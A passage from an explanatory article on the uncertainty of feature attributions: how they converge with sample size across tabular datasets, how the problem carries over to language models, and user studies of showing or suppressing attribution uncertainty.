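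They then calculated the rank correlation between sample size and each of two kinds of agreement. The first is agreement between copies of the same type of model trained on different parts of the data. The second is agreement with a consensus, which they defined as the average importance across all the models at the largest sample size.

| Dataset | Records | Same type of model | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
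| COMPAS | 18,876 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,240 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Student | 100 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Agreement with the consensus clearly rose on three datasets. On the student data, the models agreed closely from the start because the task was easy. On German Credit, none of the three models did noticeably better than chance, so their agreement could not matter. Only the COMPAS correlation in the first column remained significant after Poiret and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

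Some convergence toward the consensus is almost inevitable, because the consensus is an average of the models' importance vectors. Suppose three models each end up relying on a single, different feature. Their importance vectors have a cosine similarity of 0 with one another but 0.58 with their average. As the sample grows and each model's vector approaches its final value, all three move closer to the consensus without moving closer to each other. Comparing the models in pairs would avoid this problem.

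Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the diabetes data, models trained on the smallest samples often shared top features but predicted poorly. Agreement fell as the sample grew, then rose again. Mean absolute scores, like model reliance, don't show whether a sign has reversed.

Poiret and colleagues found that importances varied widely with fewer than 128 records and suggest using their procedure to work out how much data is enough. A single threshold is unlikely to suit every dataset. For a weight estimated at 0.3 to have only a 2.5% chance of being negative, the earlier linear regression with a noise variance of 1 needs about 43 records if its two features are independent, but about 2,150 if their correlation is 0.99. A bank should therefore check whether its attributions still change as it adds records, and check this separately for features as closely related as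 debt and credit lines.

### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data and small images, for which researchers can train dozens or hundreds of models. The developer of a large language model can rarely afford to train it twice, so anyone studying its attributions needs a cheaper substitute for retraining.

One option is to train a single language model and fine-tune several copies for the task with different seeds. Poiret and colleagues suggest that models starting from the same pretrained state might give more similar explanations, but they did not test this and leave open whether the explanations would be better. The copies could agree because they all inherited the same mistake. Like the trees of one forest in *UbiQTree*, the copies can't show what a model trained from scratch would have done.

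Other substitutes measure different things. Successive checkpoints from one training run share most of their training, so they probably understate the variation between separate runs. Rewording a prompt, like adding noise to tabular data, changes the input and not the model, so it can't show whether another model would give a different explanation.

### What people do when they see the uncertainty

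An applicant could ignore an interval, misread it or use it to make a better decision. In *Show or Suppress?* (2021), Wang and colleagues tested how people use uncertain attributions, though the uncertainty came from noisy measurements rather than from the choice of model. Participants played a quality inspector who accepted or rejected wines with the help of a system that predicted a score from five chemical properties, two of which had uncertain readings.

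The researchers compared five versions of the system, one without explanations and four with them. Of those four, the baseline gave each property's attribution as a single number. "Show" added the attribution's uncertainty. "Suppress" shrank the attributions of uncertain properties and moved some of the credit to the others, and the last version did both. Of 270 online workers who tried the survey, 147 passed a screening quiz and 131 remained in the analysis. Each used two of the five versions, with 15 wines per version. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people.

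Showing people the uncertainty slowed them from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine and did not improve their decisions. They made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15, not significantly different from the baseline's 12.6. Their trust and confidence didn't change significantly either. Suppression raised the number of correct decisions to 13.9 and raised trust from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree" that the system could be trusted.

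These results seem to favour suppression, but the system's predictions were on the right side of the cut-off for every wine. Anyone who always followed them would have made no mistakes, so a display that increased people's trust in the system was likely to improve their decisions. If the system had sometimes been wrong, the same display could have led people to accept more errors. Wang and colleagues deliberately left it to later work to examine whether people's trust was justified.

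Suppression also makes the explanation describe the model less accurately. One interviewee saw alcohol's score shrink from −6.1 to −0.1, although the model used alcohol just as before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some users might wrongly conclude that a suppressed feature hardly matters. If our bank suppressed the score for credit lines and assigned all the attribution to debt, it would describe the model $0.8d$ while using model A to decide.

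The interviews help explain why showing the uncertainty had no clear average effect. Some people imagined the worst case and lowered their estimate of a wine's quality, while another added the uncertainty to the score because the wine might be better than predicted. One woman believed that a low vinegar reading should improve the wine, but the system gave it a score of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. She took the uncertainty as grounds to raise her estimate by a full point. In the online experiment, when the uncertainty was shown, people who were more comfortable with uncertainty stayed closer to the system's score than people who were less comfortable with it. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an average over all users can hide opposite reactions.

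Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, designed an experiment on trust calibration, which means matching people's trust in a system to how trustworthy it is. They assigned 96 people to see only accuracy figures for models that recognise handwritten digits. Another 100 people also saw a map of the whole dataset that marked uncertain images, with examples. An image counted as uncertain if the model was unsure of it or someone could easily manipulate it to fool the model.

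Participants in the second group rated two models with equal accuracy. One marked badly written digits as uncertain and the other marked clear ones, so people had a way to recognise the better model. The two uncertainty maps also differed in how many images they marked, which makes it harder to tell what people based their ratings on. This design can test whether a map of predictive uncertainty helps people judge a model, but not how they respond to uncertain attributions, because the map contains no feature scores.

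Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, divide a prediction's uncertainty among its features. Their network tries to reconstruct each input $x$ from its own compressed version of it. With $\hat x_j$ for the reconstructed value of feature $j$ and $\phi_j$ for the feature's attribution, the uncertainty is

$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j |x_j - \hat x_j|\,\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

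A feature contributes a lot to the uncertainty if the network reconstructs it badly and also relies on it. In a user study, medical experts who saw these contributions were reportedly more confident in correct predictions and less confident in incorrect ones than when they saw only the total uncertainty. This result is closer to what a bank needs than a gain in trust alone, because the experts also saw wrong predictions.

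One of their examples shows how such a display could change what a doctor does next. The model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man, with a total uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist responded that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much he smoked. The method had no data on the amount, so it could direct the oncologist's attention to the feature but could not identify the reason for the uncertainty.

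The method uses a single network, so it would not detect that models A and B disagree about our applicant's credit lines. No participant in these three studies saw an attribution whose sign depended on which model the developer had trained. To test whether seeing one changes decisions, researchers could tell some participants that their credit lines raised their risk, and others that the credit lines raised it in one good model and lowered it in another. They could then record how many in each group choose to close credit lines and how many choose to pay off debt.
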